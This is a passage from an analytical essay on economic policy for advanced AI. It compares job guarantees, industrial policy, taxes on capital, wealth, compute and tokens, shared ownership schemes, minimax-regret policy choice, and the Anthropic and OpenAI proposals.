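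In a cleaner test, published in 2022, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues gave some Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh a job and others the same money without one. Among the 745 participants, paid work improved psychological wellbeing substantially more than cash alone, and 66 per cent of the workers were willing to carry on temporarily without pay. The difference is hard to explain by money, though it might be smaller elsewhere, because refugees in a camp have very few other ways to fill a day.

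Most of the other evidence comes from societies where adults are expected to work. Retirees have usually finished a career, and a 25-year-old who never starts one may not adapt as well. Retirement also appears to speed up cognitive decline, which could matter more over sixty years than over twenty. Volunteering may help. Some studies of older adults find benefits from as little as an hour or two a week.

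The pressure to work could weaken if AI displaced nearly everyone. British research finds that unemployment hurts less when a person's partner or neighbours are also out of work. The first people to lose their jobs to AI may therefore suffer most and benefit most from a job guarantee. However, job loss increases mortality more where local unemployment is high.

### How industrial policy could support an income guarantee

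Unlike the policies above, which all start with the worker, industrial policy starts with the employer or the industry, through subsidies, cheap loans, public purchasing, tariffs or faster permits. The abstract of *Economic Policy for AGI* doesn't define "targeted" or name any sectors, but such a policy could support a negative income tax in at least three ways.

Industrial policy could create jobs and so reduce the number of people who need the payment. If a $100,000 subsidy creates a job that lasts ten years, and the person who takes it would otherwise have earned nothing, the state saves up to $120,000 in payments. If half of the subsidised jobs would have existed anyway, each extra job costs $200,000 and the state loses money.

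It could also make essentials cheaper, so that a $12,000 guarantee buys more. Energy is a good candidate. Anthropic wants faster approval for power plants, transmission lines and data centres in the United States, where connecting a new power plant to the grid typically takes four to six years. Tyler Cowen, a free-market economist who advises the company, supports this too.

Finally, it could build up industries at home that the government can tax, which matters most to countries that would otherwise import their AI.

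### Whether industrial policy creates jobs

The most relevant evidence comes from Britain, where Chiara Criscuolo and colleagues studied investment subsidies for firms in poorer areas, using changes in European Union rules about which areas qualified. They reported in 2019 that raising the maximum subsidy by 10 percentage points increased manufacturing employment by about 10 per cent. All of the gain came from small firms. Large companies took the money without expanding their activity, and the subsidies did not make firms more productive.

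South Korea is the usual example of successful industrial policy. From 1973 to 1979, its government promoted heavy industries such as steel and shipbuilding. Nathan Lane found that the targeted industries grew faster than others, kept their advantage after the support ended, and benefited the firms that bought from them. The Tennessee Valley Authority brought dams and cheap electricity to a poor part of the American South from the 1930s, and it also had lasting effects on local factory jobs. But Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti estimated that losses elsewhere in the country cancelled out the gains from clustering industry there.

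Critics argue that governments are bad at choosing what to support. In 2017 Wisconsin offered the electronics manufacturer Foxconn nearly $3 billion in tax credits for a factory with 13,000 jobs. By 2021 the plan had shrunk to 1,454 jobs and $80 million in credits. The state lost little on the credits, because it paid only for jobs that existed, but local governments had already spent heavily on land and roads in the area, where Microsoft has since built a data centre. A government can limit such losses by paying for results and by backing several projects at once, as the United States did with Covid vaccines.

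Capture is harder to prevent because firms that receive support have money and a strong reason to lobby for more, while the taxpayers who fund it barely notice the cost. South Korea tied much of its support to exports, which a firm can't easily fake, but it was also a dictatorship that could withstand opposition from business owners. AI companies are now among those proposing industrial policy. In *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, a commentary in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Nicastro (2026) welcomes the deregulation in OpenAI's proposals but rejects their central planning and redistribution as old ideas that have already failed. The deregulation deserves scrutiny too, since faster permits for data centres would benefit the companies asking for them.

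AI creates a further problem that the older evidence can't resolve. A Korean shipyard in the 1970s needed thousands of workers, but an investment subsidy today may pay for machines that replace them. To create jobs, a government would have to support work that people will keep doing for longer, such as nursing, childcare or repairing homes. Much of that would mean hiring people for public services, which is close to a job guarantee. Otherwise, the government might subsidise a highly profitable factory with thirty employees, and the public would share in the profits only if the state taxed them or owned part of the firm.

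## Taxing capital and AI, and sharing ownership

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 55 and owners of capital 45. The state taxes labour income at 30 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent, so it collects 16.5 from wages and 6.75 from capital, or 23.25 in all. If AI cuts the workers' share to 20 per cent, the state collects 6 from wages and 12 from capital. Revenue falls to 18, although output is still 100. To collect 23.25 again, the state would have to raise the capital rate to about 21.6 per cent.

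Growth helps, because if output also rises by half, to 150, the old rates raise 27. But that is still only 18 per cent of output, and many public costs, such as nurses' pay, tend to rise with the economy. To spend the same share of output as before, a state would need almost 35, and the capital rate would again have to be 21.6 per cent.

A rate of 21.6 per cent isn't alarming. Higher spending is the greater strain, because falling wages also make income support more expensive. If a negative income tax costs an extra 10 in the economy that hasn't grown, the capital rate has to rise to 34 per cent.

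The abstract of *Economic Policy for AGI* does not endorse or reject any particular tax or shared ownership. Its aim to "democratise the gains" could mean taxing profits, spreading ownership or both. The summary of the essay by Jacobs and Imas does not endorse or reject these options either, though Constantin lists giving everyone a stake in AI-driven growth among the new institute's concerns. The arguments for and against each option therefore have to come from other research.

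### Seven taxes compared

| Tax | What it falls on | What it discourages | How people avoid it across borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital income | Profits, dividends, interest and capital gains | Saving and investment | Booking profits in a low-tax country |
| Wealth | Everything a person owns, minus debts, every year | Saving, and living in the country | Emigrating or hiding assets |
| Robots | Machines that replace workers | Automating physical work | Importing goods from robot-run factories |
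| Compute | AI chips or data centres | Building data centres | Renting computing power abroad |
| Tokens | Use of AI models | Using AI | Buying from a foreign provider that doesn't pay |
| Consumption | Household spending | Work, since pay buys less | Shopping or retiring abroad |
| Land | The value of a site without its buildings | Very little | Nobody can move land |

### Profits, capital income and wealth

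Economists worry about taxing capital income because the effect compounds. If someone invests $100 at 6 per cent a year for thirty years, it grows to $574. A 50 per cent tax on each year's return cuts the return to 3 per cent, and the $100 grows to only $243, which is 58 per cent less. Some people will respond by saving less or moving their money.

This problem becomes more serious as AI advances. In the most extreme scenario described by Growiec and colleagues, income flows to chips, robots and other physical capital because their scarcity limits growth. The state would then have to tax the capital the economy most needs more of. Growiec and colleagues can't say how much this would slow growth, because they deliberately leave how people save out of their model.

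Monopoly profits are better to tax, since a company that earns far more than it needs to justify its investment will usually still invest after paying tax. But these profits may arrive too late. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) model an economy in which engineers build AI, translators compete with it, and doctors use it without competing with it. As AI improves, translators' pay falls, doctors' pay rises in line with output, and engineers' pay rises faster.

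If a single company controls the AI, it charges more and AI spreads more slowly. Translators lose less, but there is less extra output to share. Early on, the company's profits grow more slowly than the translators' losses, so taxing those profits can't fully compensate translators, and the state has to tax engineers as well. Later, a profit tax alone is enough to keep translators at their old standard of living.

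When AI companies compete, there are no monopoly profits to tax, so the engineers have to fund the whole transfer. Keeping translators at their old standard of living requires a tax rate that first rises and then falls, because the economy eventually grows so much that a low rate is enough. Giving them an equal share of the gains requires a rate that keeps rising. But Jackson and Kanik assume that taxes don't change how much people work, and highly paid AI engineers are among the workers most able to move abroad.

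A wealth tax covers gains that an income tax can miss. If a founder's shares rise from $1 billion to $10 billion, the United States charges no income tax on the gain until the founder sells, whereas a 2 per cent wealth tax would collect $200 million a year. But a wealth tax takes a larger share of the income from investments with low returns. At 2 per cent, it takes half the income from an asset that earns 4 per cent a year and a tenth from one that earns 20 per cent. The most successful AI investors would therefore lose only a small share of their returns.

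*Failures of Wealth Taxation* (Edwards, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that wealth taxes raise little revenue, add complexity, drive capital abroad and slow growth. European experience gives this argument some support. The OECD counted twelve member countries with a wealth tax in 1990 and four in 2017. In *The Hidden Cost of a Federal Wealth Tax* (Freedom Frequency, 2026), the economist John Cochrane makes a narrower objection to a proposed 5 per cent federal tax on billionaires. Supporters expect the tax to raise trillions of dollars, but Cochrane points out that their projections treat investment and behaviour as fixed.

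In Wossnig's simulation, people can hide wealth or move it abroad, but a wealth tax still reduces the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to 0.15. The coefficient is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. This result calls for caution because the simulation treats all firms as a single sector, so it can't show whether fewer people would start companies, which is one of Cochrane's main concerns.

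### Robots, chips and tokens

A robot tax is hard to design because robots are hard to define. A mechanical arm in a car factory clearly counts, but a supermarket's self-checkout is less clear, and software that replaces translators has no physical form. Growiec and colleagues discuss taxing electricity instead, because meters already measure it. An electricity tax would also fall on households and aluminium smelters, unless it covered only data centres, as Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed.

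A robot tax might be needed only for a generation. João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found that the best rate falls to zero over time, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note. The rate falls because workers who chose their occupation before the robots arrived eventually retire, and younger workers can choose with automation in mind.

Advanced AI chips are easier to count, because few companies make them. The state could tax the chips or sell permits to build with them. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, countries cap the production of robots and compute, auction permits to companies and pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Growiec and colleagues treat this as equivalent to a capital tax that funds a UBI. The permits are harder to evade, because a company has to buy them before it builds. But the scheme depends on governments agreeing on a cap and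 monitoring one another, whereas a single country can tax chips alone.

AI models read and write text in small chunks called tokens, and providers usually charge by the token. Wossnig lists several American proposals from 2026. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge per token. Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo suggested a 10 per cent surcharge on token bills, and Dario Amodei suggested a 3 per cent levy on revenue from model use.

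A fixed charge per token would soon be too large relative to the price, as the writer Dave Friedman pointed out in reply to Cuban, because the price of tokens has fallen roughly two-hundredfold a year. Suppose a million tokens cost $10 and the tax is $1. If prices keep falling at that rate, the same tokens will cost 5 cents a year later, and the tax will be twenty times the price. Providers also decide how to split text into tokens, so they could lower their tax bill just by splitting it into fewer. A percentage surcharge largely avoids both problems.

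Friedman also worries that taxing American providers would subsidise foreign ones. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) defines the tax as a surcharge on model use at the point of sale. If it applied to every sale in the country, it would also cover sales by foreign providers, much as value-added tax (VAT) covers imports. It would still not apply to a company that runs a freely available model on its own computers, because there is no sale to tax.

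Whether a token tax could keep raising money depends on who profits from AI in the long run. Growiec and colleagues rank it as the least effective option they studied. The tax could reduce inequality in the short run, since few people own AI companies, but they expect software to become so abundant that almost all of its income goes to hardware owners. Wossnig assumes instead that the owner of the leading AI can keep charging for it. The owner's profits are about an eighth of output in his main simulations, and could reach a quarter or more if its pricing power grows. Growiec and colleagues are more likely to be right if free models stay close behind the best ones, but a tax on AI revenue could remain valuable for decades if one or two companies pull far ahead.

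### Consumption and land

A consumption tax does not penalise saving if its rate stays the same. With VAT at 20 per cent, $120 buys $100 of goods today. If the $120 is saved instead, VAT will take the same fraction of whatever it grows to when it is spent. VAT also applies to imports, so a company's location matters less. Growiec and colleagues cite Korinek and Lockwood, who conclude that consumption taxes could play a primary role while labour's share of income is falling.

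The drawback of a VAT is that a family that spends its whole income pays the tax on all of it, while a billionaire who spends 1 per cent of their income pays it on only that 1 per cent. The tax also cuts the value of the income support it is meant to fund. If a new 20 per cent VAT passes fully into prices, a $12,000 guarantee buys only what $10,000 bought before. The state can raise the guarantee to make up for this, but that uses part of the revenue.

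Consumption taxes could also eventually fail, because companies in a fully automated economy might put most of their output into more chips and robots, which households never buy. The state would then have to tax capital directly.

Economists favour land as a tax base because nobody can reduce its supply or move it abroad. In May 2026 New York State authorised a land value tax for New York City, which would let the city recover some of the value that public transport adds to nearby land (Schwartz, 2026, *New York State authorizes a land value tax that could provide billions*). But the tax base is small. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income. In the economy at the start of this section, taxing all of that income would raise less than 5, when the state needs 23.25. The share could grow if data centres compete for sites and power,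 but the researchers who made the estimate think a large rise may take a long time.

### A tax to slow automation

For most of these taxes, any slowdown in automation is an unwanted side effect. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas want a tax intended to slow automation, because each company that replaces a worker ignores most of the resulting loss of customers.

In their model's illustrative example, seven identical firms share a market. A worker costs 1 per task and AI costs 0.30, so automating a task saves 0.70. The displaced worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost pay from a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the unrecovered pay on the seven firms' products. Each automated task therefore costs the firms 0.35 in sales together. The firm that automated it loses only a seventh of that, or 0.05, so it still gains 0.65.

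Firms automate the easiest tasks first. The cost of fitting AI into the next task rises steadily from 0 for the first to 1 for the last, so each firm stops at 65 per cent of tasks, where this cost equals its gain of 0.65. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full 0.35 in lost sales and stop at 35 per cent. By going further, they lose about three-quarters of the extra profit they could have made from automation, and workers lose more jobs. Firms that foresee this still automate 65 per cent of tasks, because that is the most profitable choice for each firm whatever its rivals do.

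Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare several remedies.

- **An automation tax** of 0.30 per task, equal to the loss that falls on rivals, reduces each firm's gain to 0.35. Every firm then stops at 35 per cent.
- **A UBI** gives customers more to spend, but they receive it whether or not they have a job. Automating one more task still costs the firm only 0.05 in sales, so it makes the same choice.
- **A capital income tax** takes the same fraction of profit either way. If automating a task adds 0.10 to profit, a 30 per cent tax leaves 0.07, and the firm still goes ahead.
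- **Retraining and wage insurance** help partially, by replacing more of the pay that workers lose.

A negative income tax, which they don't model, should work more like wage insurance than a UBI, because the payment rises when someone loses their pay. If it raised the recovered share from 30 to 50 per cent, excess automation would shrink from 30 percentage points to about 21.

The conclusion that only an automation tax fully solves the problem depends heavily on how owners spend their profits. In the basic model, they spend none of them on the firms' products. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend some of their profits in the same market, the problem shrinks, and with the numbers above it disappears if they spend half. That is implausible for a single industry but much more plausible for a whole economy, where profits that owners don't spend on themselves may pay for new factories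 and data centres. In an interview with Patel, Imas and Trammell discussed why a collapse in demand is unlikely.

The model also measures everything in money. The seven firms in the basic version always sell the same quantity, so lost spending only lowers prices. Lower prices hurt the firms but benefit anyone still buying, and the model doesn't count this benefit. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept a similar point about AI that raises output. The uncounted benefit weakens their claim that excess automation is pure waste, although cheaper goods do little for someone with no income.

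Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test other assumptions themselves. Falling wages make automation less attractive but don't close the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them jointly. More competition widens the gap, while a monopolist has none because it bears the whole loss. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy. They doubt this will happen, since workers in past mass layoffs suffered large and lasting losses of pay.

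Collecting the tax would be difficult. An inspector could compare an old translation agency's payroll with its AI bills, but a new agency that never employed translators would have no record of replacing anyone. If new firms escaped the tax this way, they would have an advantage over those that still employed people. Firms could also automate abroad, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or a border charge like the ones some countries use for carbon.

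Falling profits alongside mass layoffs would be the clearest sign that their theory was right. They acknowledge that too few workers have been displaced to produce this, and they describe their result as a vulnerability, not a current crisis. An automation tax looks premature on this evidence, though governments could start collecting the data they would need to run one.

### Who should own the machines

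Giving workers shares in their own employer would barely slow automation in this model. Even if workers received all the profits, excess automation would fall only from 30 percentage points to about 26. Firms wouldn't share profits voluntarily, since they would get back about 7 cents in sales for each dollar they gave away. The better arguments for sharing ownership are about income and power.

Trammell and Ho assume that the state raises the same revenue under each of the main proposals, and compare how much control each gives citizens over the assets that produce the income. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. Universal basic capital (UBC) gives each citizen assets such as company shares.

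| | UBI | Sovereign wealth fund | UBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the assets | Private investors | The state | Each citizen |
| How citizens influence firms | By electing the politicians who tax and regulate them | Through the state, as a shareholder | By voting their own shares |
| If a firm moves abroad | The state may lose the tax | The state keeps its dividends | Citizens keep their dividends |
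| What people may sell | They have no assets to sell, and the state may ban borrowing against future payments | Nothing | Depends on the rules |

Citizens would have even less control than under a UBI if they relied on the rich choosing to give money away. At the other extreme, they would own equipment with a "kill switch" that let them shut it down, much as workers now withdraw their labour in a strike. Trammell and Ho include this option mainly to show how far the idea of citizen control could go, and they recognise the immense risks of fitting such switches to vital infrastructure.

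The order isn't strict. A fund that votes a large block of shares on behalf of a democratic government might influence a company more than millions of small shareholders would, and UBC shares might carry no votes.

The state could also pay everyone cash and let them buy shares themselves. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why it might not. People may save too little or invest badly, especially if they are used to living on wages. Wide ownership may also protect others by making it harder for a few rich people to gain political control. And a large fund can invest more cheaply than individuals can, or buy into private companies that aren't open to small investors.

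Even with equal revenue, a UBI gets money to people sooner than buying shares does. If the state has $10,000 per person to spend each year, a UBI pays out the full amount immediately. If the state instead buys shares that return 5 per cent, the first year's purchase brings in $500 a year, and it takes twenty years of purchases to reach $10,000 a year. A translator who has just lost her work can't wait that long. The state could move faster by taking shares instead of buying them. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan by Garman in which large firms give part of their market value to a public fund, which issues everyone an equal number of "supershares".

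Shares in AI companies act as insurance because they would be worth most if AI displaces many workers, and less if wages hold up. The government would benefit from buying them early, since they will probably have become expensive by the time displacement is obvious.

Norway's oil fund shows what a fund can achieve. It held about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or more than $350,000 per Norwegian. Spending 3 per cent of that a year would provide almost $11,000 per person, close to the $12,000 guarantee used earlier, though Norway spends the money on public services. But Norway has been saving oil revenue since 1996, and few countries have as much to save.

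Alaska's oil fund pays residents an annual dividend, which makes it a closer model for a basic income. In 2016 the governor roughly halved the dividend to help fill a budget gap. The people's ownership of the fund didn't protect their payments. UBC would offer more protection, since the state would have to take away property each citizen legally owns.

Whether to let people sell their holdings is a harder choice. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for very little, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry, partly through rigged auctions. Growiec and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't be able to sell or accumulate UBC holdings, because UBC would then lose most of its effect on inequality. But someone with a medical bill might badly need to sell. A sensible compromise might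 allow people to sell a small part of their holding, or to switch it between approved funds.

A more unusual idea is to hand out computing power. In 2024 Sam Altman suggested that everyone might receive a share of a future AI model's computing capacity, to use, resell or donate. A translator could use her share to run AI agents and start a business. If she only wanted to pay the rent, she would have to sell the computing time, and her income would then depend on its price. Cheaper chips would therefore reduce her income, even though they would help people who use compute.

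### Why Growiec and colleagues favour shared capital

Growiec and colleagues judge policies by whether they would still reduce inequality once machines do all the work. Only physical capital would then earn much, so they favour either UBC or the UBI described earlier, which is funded by capital taxes and grows with capital income.

Taxing capital income and sharing ownership can produce the same incomes. In the earlier example, a 30 per cent tax on capital income, with the revenue split equally between two people, left the rich owner with $85,000 and the other person with $15,000. They would receive the same amounts if the state instead divided 30 per cent of the assets equally between them.

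The two policies differ when the rich owner resists. If he moves his profits to a tax haven, the tax raises nothing and the payment stops, but the stakes still earn dividends. He also has a reason to lobby every year for a smaller payment. Growiec and colleagues call their view of these incentives speculative, but it seems reasonable. UBC would probably face its strongest resistance once, when the state acquired the assets, though later governments could still change company law or tax the dividends heavily.

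UBC is also the only policy examined that changes who owns capital. A capital tax that funds a UBI reduces income inequality too, both before and after full automation, but leaves ownership just as concentrated.

Growiec and colleagues' ranking covers inequality but not total income. Investors who expect the state to take 30 per cent of their shares may invest less, as they would under a tax. Growiec and colleagues don't estimate either effect, but they note that UBC might make highly distortionary capital taxes unnecessary.

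### Countries that own little AI

The tax base is much weaker in a country that imports its AI. In the earlier example, workers receive 20 and capital 80. If local companies paid 30 of that 80 to a foreign AI provider in licence fees, they would deduct the fees from taxable profit as a business cost. Revenue would fall from 18 to 13.5, and getting back to 23.25 would require a 34.5 per cent tax on the remaining 50 of capital income.

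A 15 per cent withholding tax, which local companies deduct from the fees before sending them abroad, would recover 4.5. Wossnig recommends this kind of levy for importing countries, along with a tax on AI revenue earned from local customers. A wealth tax doesn't help these countries much, because the AI's owners live abroad. In his simulation, foreigners gradually acquire about 70 per cent of the country's capital, and almost all of it if AI profits keep growing.

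Existing agreements limit what governments can tax. The tax treaty between Britain and the United States, for example, generally rules out withholding tax on royalties. A tax on digital revenue avoids that problem but risks a trade dispute. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Britain has kept its 2 per cent tax.

UBC is also less useful if it covers only domestic companies, since citizens would own shares in the firms that pay the licence fees but not in the firm that receives them. Garman's plan could avoid this problem by basing a company's contribution on its sales in the country. Alternatively, a sovereign wealth fund could buy shares in foreign AI and chip companies, as Norway's already does, without needing any treaty partner to agree. The dividends would bring back some of the money that leaves in fees.

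Poor countries have the fewest options. Call centres and similar services employ well over a million people in the Philippines, many of them serving American customers. If AI takes over that work, the Philippines loses the wages and the profits go to the United States. The Philippine government can't tax the AI, because neither the AI nor its customers are in the Philippines, and it has no oil fund to buy shares with. Growiec and colleagues cite the argument that full automation would require a global UBI. No institution today has the power to raise the taxes for one, and American voters might not want to share the revenue.

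## Choosing a policy mix when the future is uncertain

*Economic Policy for AGI* recommends introducing policies in phases, anchored by a negative income tax (NIT). The abstract doesn't list the phases or say what would prompt a government to move from one to the next. The words "phased" and "anchored" suggest that the NIT stays in place throughout, while other measures are added and removed.

An NIT suits that role because a government can adapt it without replacing it. Payments already rise when earnings fall. If displacement worsens, parliament can raise the guarantee or start counting capital income, and the same office can keep paying the same people. A government that has only retraining vouchers would have to build a payment system during a crisis.

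The evidence on individual policies suggests one possible sequence, which may not be the paper's. While displaced workers can still find other jobs, a government could run a modest NIT alongside unemployment insurance, wage insurance and sector-based training. It could also start buying shares in AI companies before displacement makes them expensive. If vacancies became scarce and electricians' pay began to fall, it would raise the NIT's guaranteed income, shift taxes from wages to capital and hire more people for public services. If the economy approached a post-labour state, it would close the training schemes and tie the guaranteed income to capital income.

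### Minimax regret

A "least regret" policy is, loosely, one that a government would be glad to have however the future turns out. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, favour policies that are robust in this sense. In its exact sense, the term means minimax regret, a decision rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. Britain's electricity system operator has used this rule, under the name "least worst regret", to decide which power lines to build when future demand is uncertain.

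The abstract of *Economic Policy for AGI* uses "least regret" loosely. It puts the term in quotation marks and gives no formula or payoffs, although the term could still be based on a formal calculation.

A policy's regret in a given future is the gap between its score and the best score that any available policy achieves there:

regret = best available score − policy's score

The minimax regret rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret across all the futures is smallest. The scores below are invented, and regrets are in brackets.

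| Policy | Mild shock | Severe displacement | Post-labour | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 10 (0) | 3 (5) | 0 (10) | 10 |
| NIT | 8 (2) | 8 (0) | 6 (4) | **4** |
| UBI | 4 (6) | 7 (1) | 10 (0) | 6 |

Retraining is the best policy for a mild shock, where the negative income tax (NIT) scores 2 points lower. Universal basic income (UBI) is best in a post-labour economy, where the NIT scores 4 points lower. The NIT is best in only one of the three futures, but it wins because its largest shortfall, 4 points, is smaller than any other policy's.

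### How an unused policy can change the answer

Suppose somebody adds a fourth policy, such as taking every data centre into public ownership, that scores 0 in the first two futures and 13 in the third. The best available post-labour score rises from 10 to 13, which changes the regrets.

| Policy | Mild shock | Severe displacement | Post-labour | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0 | 5 | 13 | 13 |
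| NIT | 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| UBI | 6 | 1 | 3 | **6** |
| Public ownership | 10 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

The UBI now wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about the NIT or the UBI and the government isn't going to nationalise the data centres. Most people would find it odd if adding a policy that nobody chooses could change which of two others wins.

This is a practical problem for any formal ranking of AI policies. Minimax regret could pick different winners from the essay's list and the paper's longer one, even if the policies on both lists had the same scores. Researchers can check for this by removing each policy in turn and seeing whether the winner changes. The result can also depend on a single rating. In this example, the NIT wins if public ownership scores below 12 in the post-labour future and loses if it scores above 12, so one AI agent's generous rating could change the winner.

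The rule also works only if a point is worth the same in every future. If a post-labour economy were a hundred times larger than today's, regrets measured in dollars would come almost entirely from that future, and the rule would select whichever policy mix works best there. Measuring regret in wellbeing would make the futures count more equally, since an extra dollar matters less to people who are already rich, but wellbeing is harder to measure.

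### Ignoring the odds

Minimax regret does not depend on how likely each future is. On the scores in the first table, someone who is more than 75 per cent sure of a mild shock would do better on average with retraining, while someone who thinks a post-labour economy is more likely than not would do better with a UBI. Minimax regret selects the NIT in both cases, and would still select it if the chance of a post-labour economy were one in a million.

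The usual defence of choosing policies without assigning probabilities is that nobody has probabilities reliable enough to use. Expert forecasts for broad automation differ by a decade or more, and Todd's review found that most forecasters had recently expected slower progress than occurred. A finance ministry could use its best guess, but that would make the answer look better grounded than it was.

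This choice can also be defended on political grounds. Suppose one minister is certain that the shock will be mild, another is certain that work is about to disappear, and neither will accept the other's probabilities. With the NIT, the first believes the country is giving up 2 points and the second believes it is giving up 4. Under every other choice in the first table, one of them would believe the country is giving up more.

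Both arguments have some merit, but complete ignorance is rare. Most people who follow the subject could at least rule out some extreme beliefs, and with these scores that is enough to choose a policy. The NIT has the highest average score for anyone who puts the chance of a mild shock below about 71 per cent and the chance of a post-labour economy below 20 per cent. Reporting this range would be more useful than reporting only the minimax winner, because readers could see whether their own beliefs fell inside it.

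The choice of futures can also distort the result. In all three futures above, the state can pay for whatever it chooses. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) considers a case in which displacement coincides with inflation or a fiscal crisis. Governments would then need reforms that require no new spending, such as regulatory changes or mandatory private insurance. Adding that future could make the NIT and the UBI look much worse.

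### The cost of waiting

In these tables, the choice is permanent. A government that could switch policies instantly and for free would have no regret, since it would use retraining in a mild shock and a UBI in a post-labour economy, but switching takes time.

If the scores are points per year and it takes three years to pass an NIT and start paying it, a government that relies on retraining until severe displacement arrives loses 5 points a year for three years, or 15 in total. A government that already has an NIT loses 2 points for every year the shock stays mild. Starting early therefore loses fewer points if severe displacement arrives within seven and a half years.

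Passing the law now but making payments conditional on a trigger could be cheaper still. The basic appeal of this phased strategy is that, if the trigger works, the government can keep using retraining for as long as it works best and then start the NIT without a three-year delay.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic published its framework in June 2026 as a proposal for the United States. Its measures depend mainly on the unemployment rate.

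| Unemployment | Main proposal | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts, eventually for all working-age adults | Wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that redeploy workers |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance that starts automatically | Monthly relief for people whose insurance has run out, and limits on how fast firms displace workers |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support | New taxes, possibly a UBI or sovereign wealth fund, and more public spending on work such as care and teaching |

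Like *Economic Policy for AGI*, Anthropic's framework plans for several futures and expects income support to grow as job displacement worsens. Its spending on care and teaching also resembles a targeted industrial policy. The most obvious difference is that Anthropic never mentions a negative income tax.

It does introduce something similar, but much later. In the top tier, unemployment benefits gradually move from reflecting people's old wages towards a common floor, because it becomes hard to justify basing payments on a job someone lost years ago. Monthly relief also expands to cover people who have some work but not enough. A common floor that tops up low earnings is close to a negative income tax (NIT). On this reading, the two plans differ mainly in whether they start with this kind of support or move to it later.

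Starting with a negative income tax would help people the middle tier could miss. To get that tier's monthly relief at 10 per cent unemployment, people must have exhausted their unemployment insurance or, if they are new to the job market, have documented that they searched for work for some time. A negative income tax would require neither. But neither plan does much for a translator who keeps the same clients at half the old rate.

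The investment accounts build on an existing scheme in which the federal government puts $1,000 into an account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At 6 per cent a year, that would grow to about $2,850 by the child's eighteenth birthday, which is less than three months of a $12,000-a-year guarantee. Anthropic accepts that the accounts grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon, so it argues for starting before disruption is visible. It would also open the accounts to adults in occupations exposed to AI and fund them partly with shares in AI companies, although they can currently hold only index funds.

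"Economic Policy for AGI" makes the valuable point that governments may have to withdraw policies as well as add them. Some measures that help in a temporary shock tie income more closely to having a job, so they could do harm in an economy with few jobs. Tax credits for keeping staff are a plausible example. A firm that receives them for years has a reason to lobby against their removal, so an expiry date in the original law would help.

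### What OpenAI proposes

OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) emphasises ownership more than an income guarantee. It proposes a public wealth fund that gives every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, trials of a four-day week without a pay cut, and a shift in taxation from labour towards capital. Extra help for displaced workers would start automatically when measures of disruption passed set thresholds, and end when conditions improved.

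OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has moved the same way. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that, in a May 2026 interview with *The Atlantic*, he no longer thought fixed cash payments alone would be enough. He now prefers public wealth funds or a share of computing power. This puts OpenAI further than Anthropic from the position of "Economic Policy for AGI" on cash payments.

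### What the plans ask of AI companies

The abstract of *Economic Policy for AGI* contains no specific demands of AI companies. Anthropic, by contrast, wants governments to require AI laboratories, including itself, to report how customers use their models and what happens to workers. It lists levies on tokens, computing power or AI revenue among possible taxes for the top tier, but writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that tier. OpenAI's proposal similarly leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out how to finance the wealth fund.

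The most demanding idea, which Anthropic supports, is to regulate how quickly firms displace workers once unemployment reaches roughly 10 per cent. The rules would have to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to competitors. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe the same problem and propose an automation tax to solve it. Such rules could cost AI companies a lot of revenue, but American unemployment has reached 10 per cent in only three downturns since the Second World War, so Anthropic probably won't have to act on its promise soon.

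### Whether the safety net could cope

RAND, an American research institute, has used tabletop games to study how governments would respond to a crisis. Sytsma and three colleagues report on 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. Participants from government, business and civil society worked through one of two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" or "Business and Civil Society", and identified the problems they would face and the capabilities they would need.

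Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe related RAND exercises on national security in which players receive a scenario that is both an acute crisis and a sign of where AI is heading. One person acts as the National Security Advisor and leads a discussion of what the crisis means and how the United States should respond.

In nearly all of the 26 economic games, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. Sytsma and colleagues conclude more broadly that the disruption "could outpace every tool the government currently has to respond".

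The games are weak evidence about how likely such a crisis is, because the organisers wrote the crisis into the scenario. Agreement among the 26 groups also counts for less than it seems to, since they were reacting to only two scenarios. The games are more informative about preparation, because participants with relevant experience evidently found little in the current system that they expected to work.

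The pandemic tested part of this. In March 2020 Congress passed a huge expansion of unemployment benefits just two weeks after the declaration of a national emergency. More than six million people then filed claims in a single week. Many states had decades-old computer systems that couldn't handle the volume, took months to deliver the emergency extensions and paid out billions of dollars improperly. Congress had added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefits, partly because those systems couldn't calculate a percentage of each person's old wage. As a result, many low-paid workers received more than they had earned.

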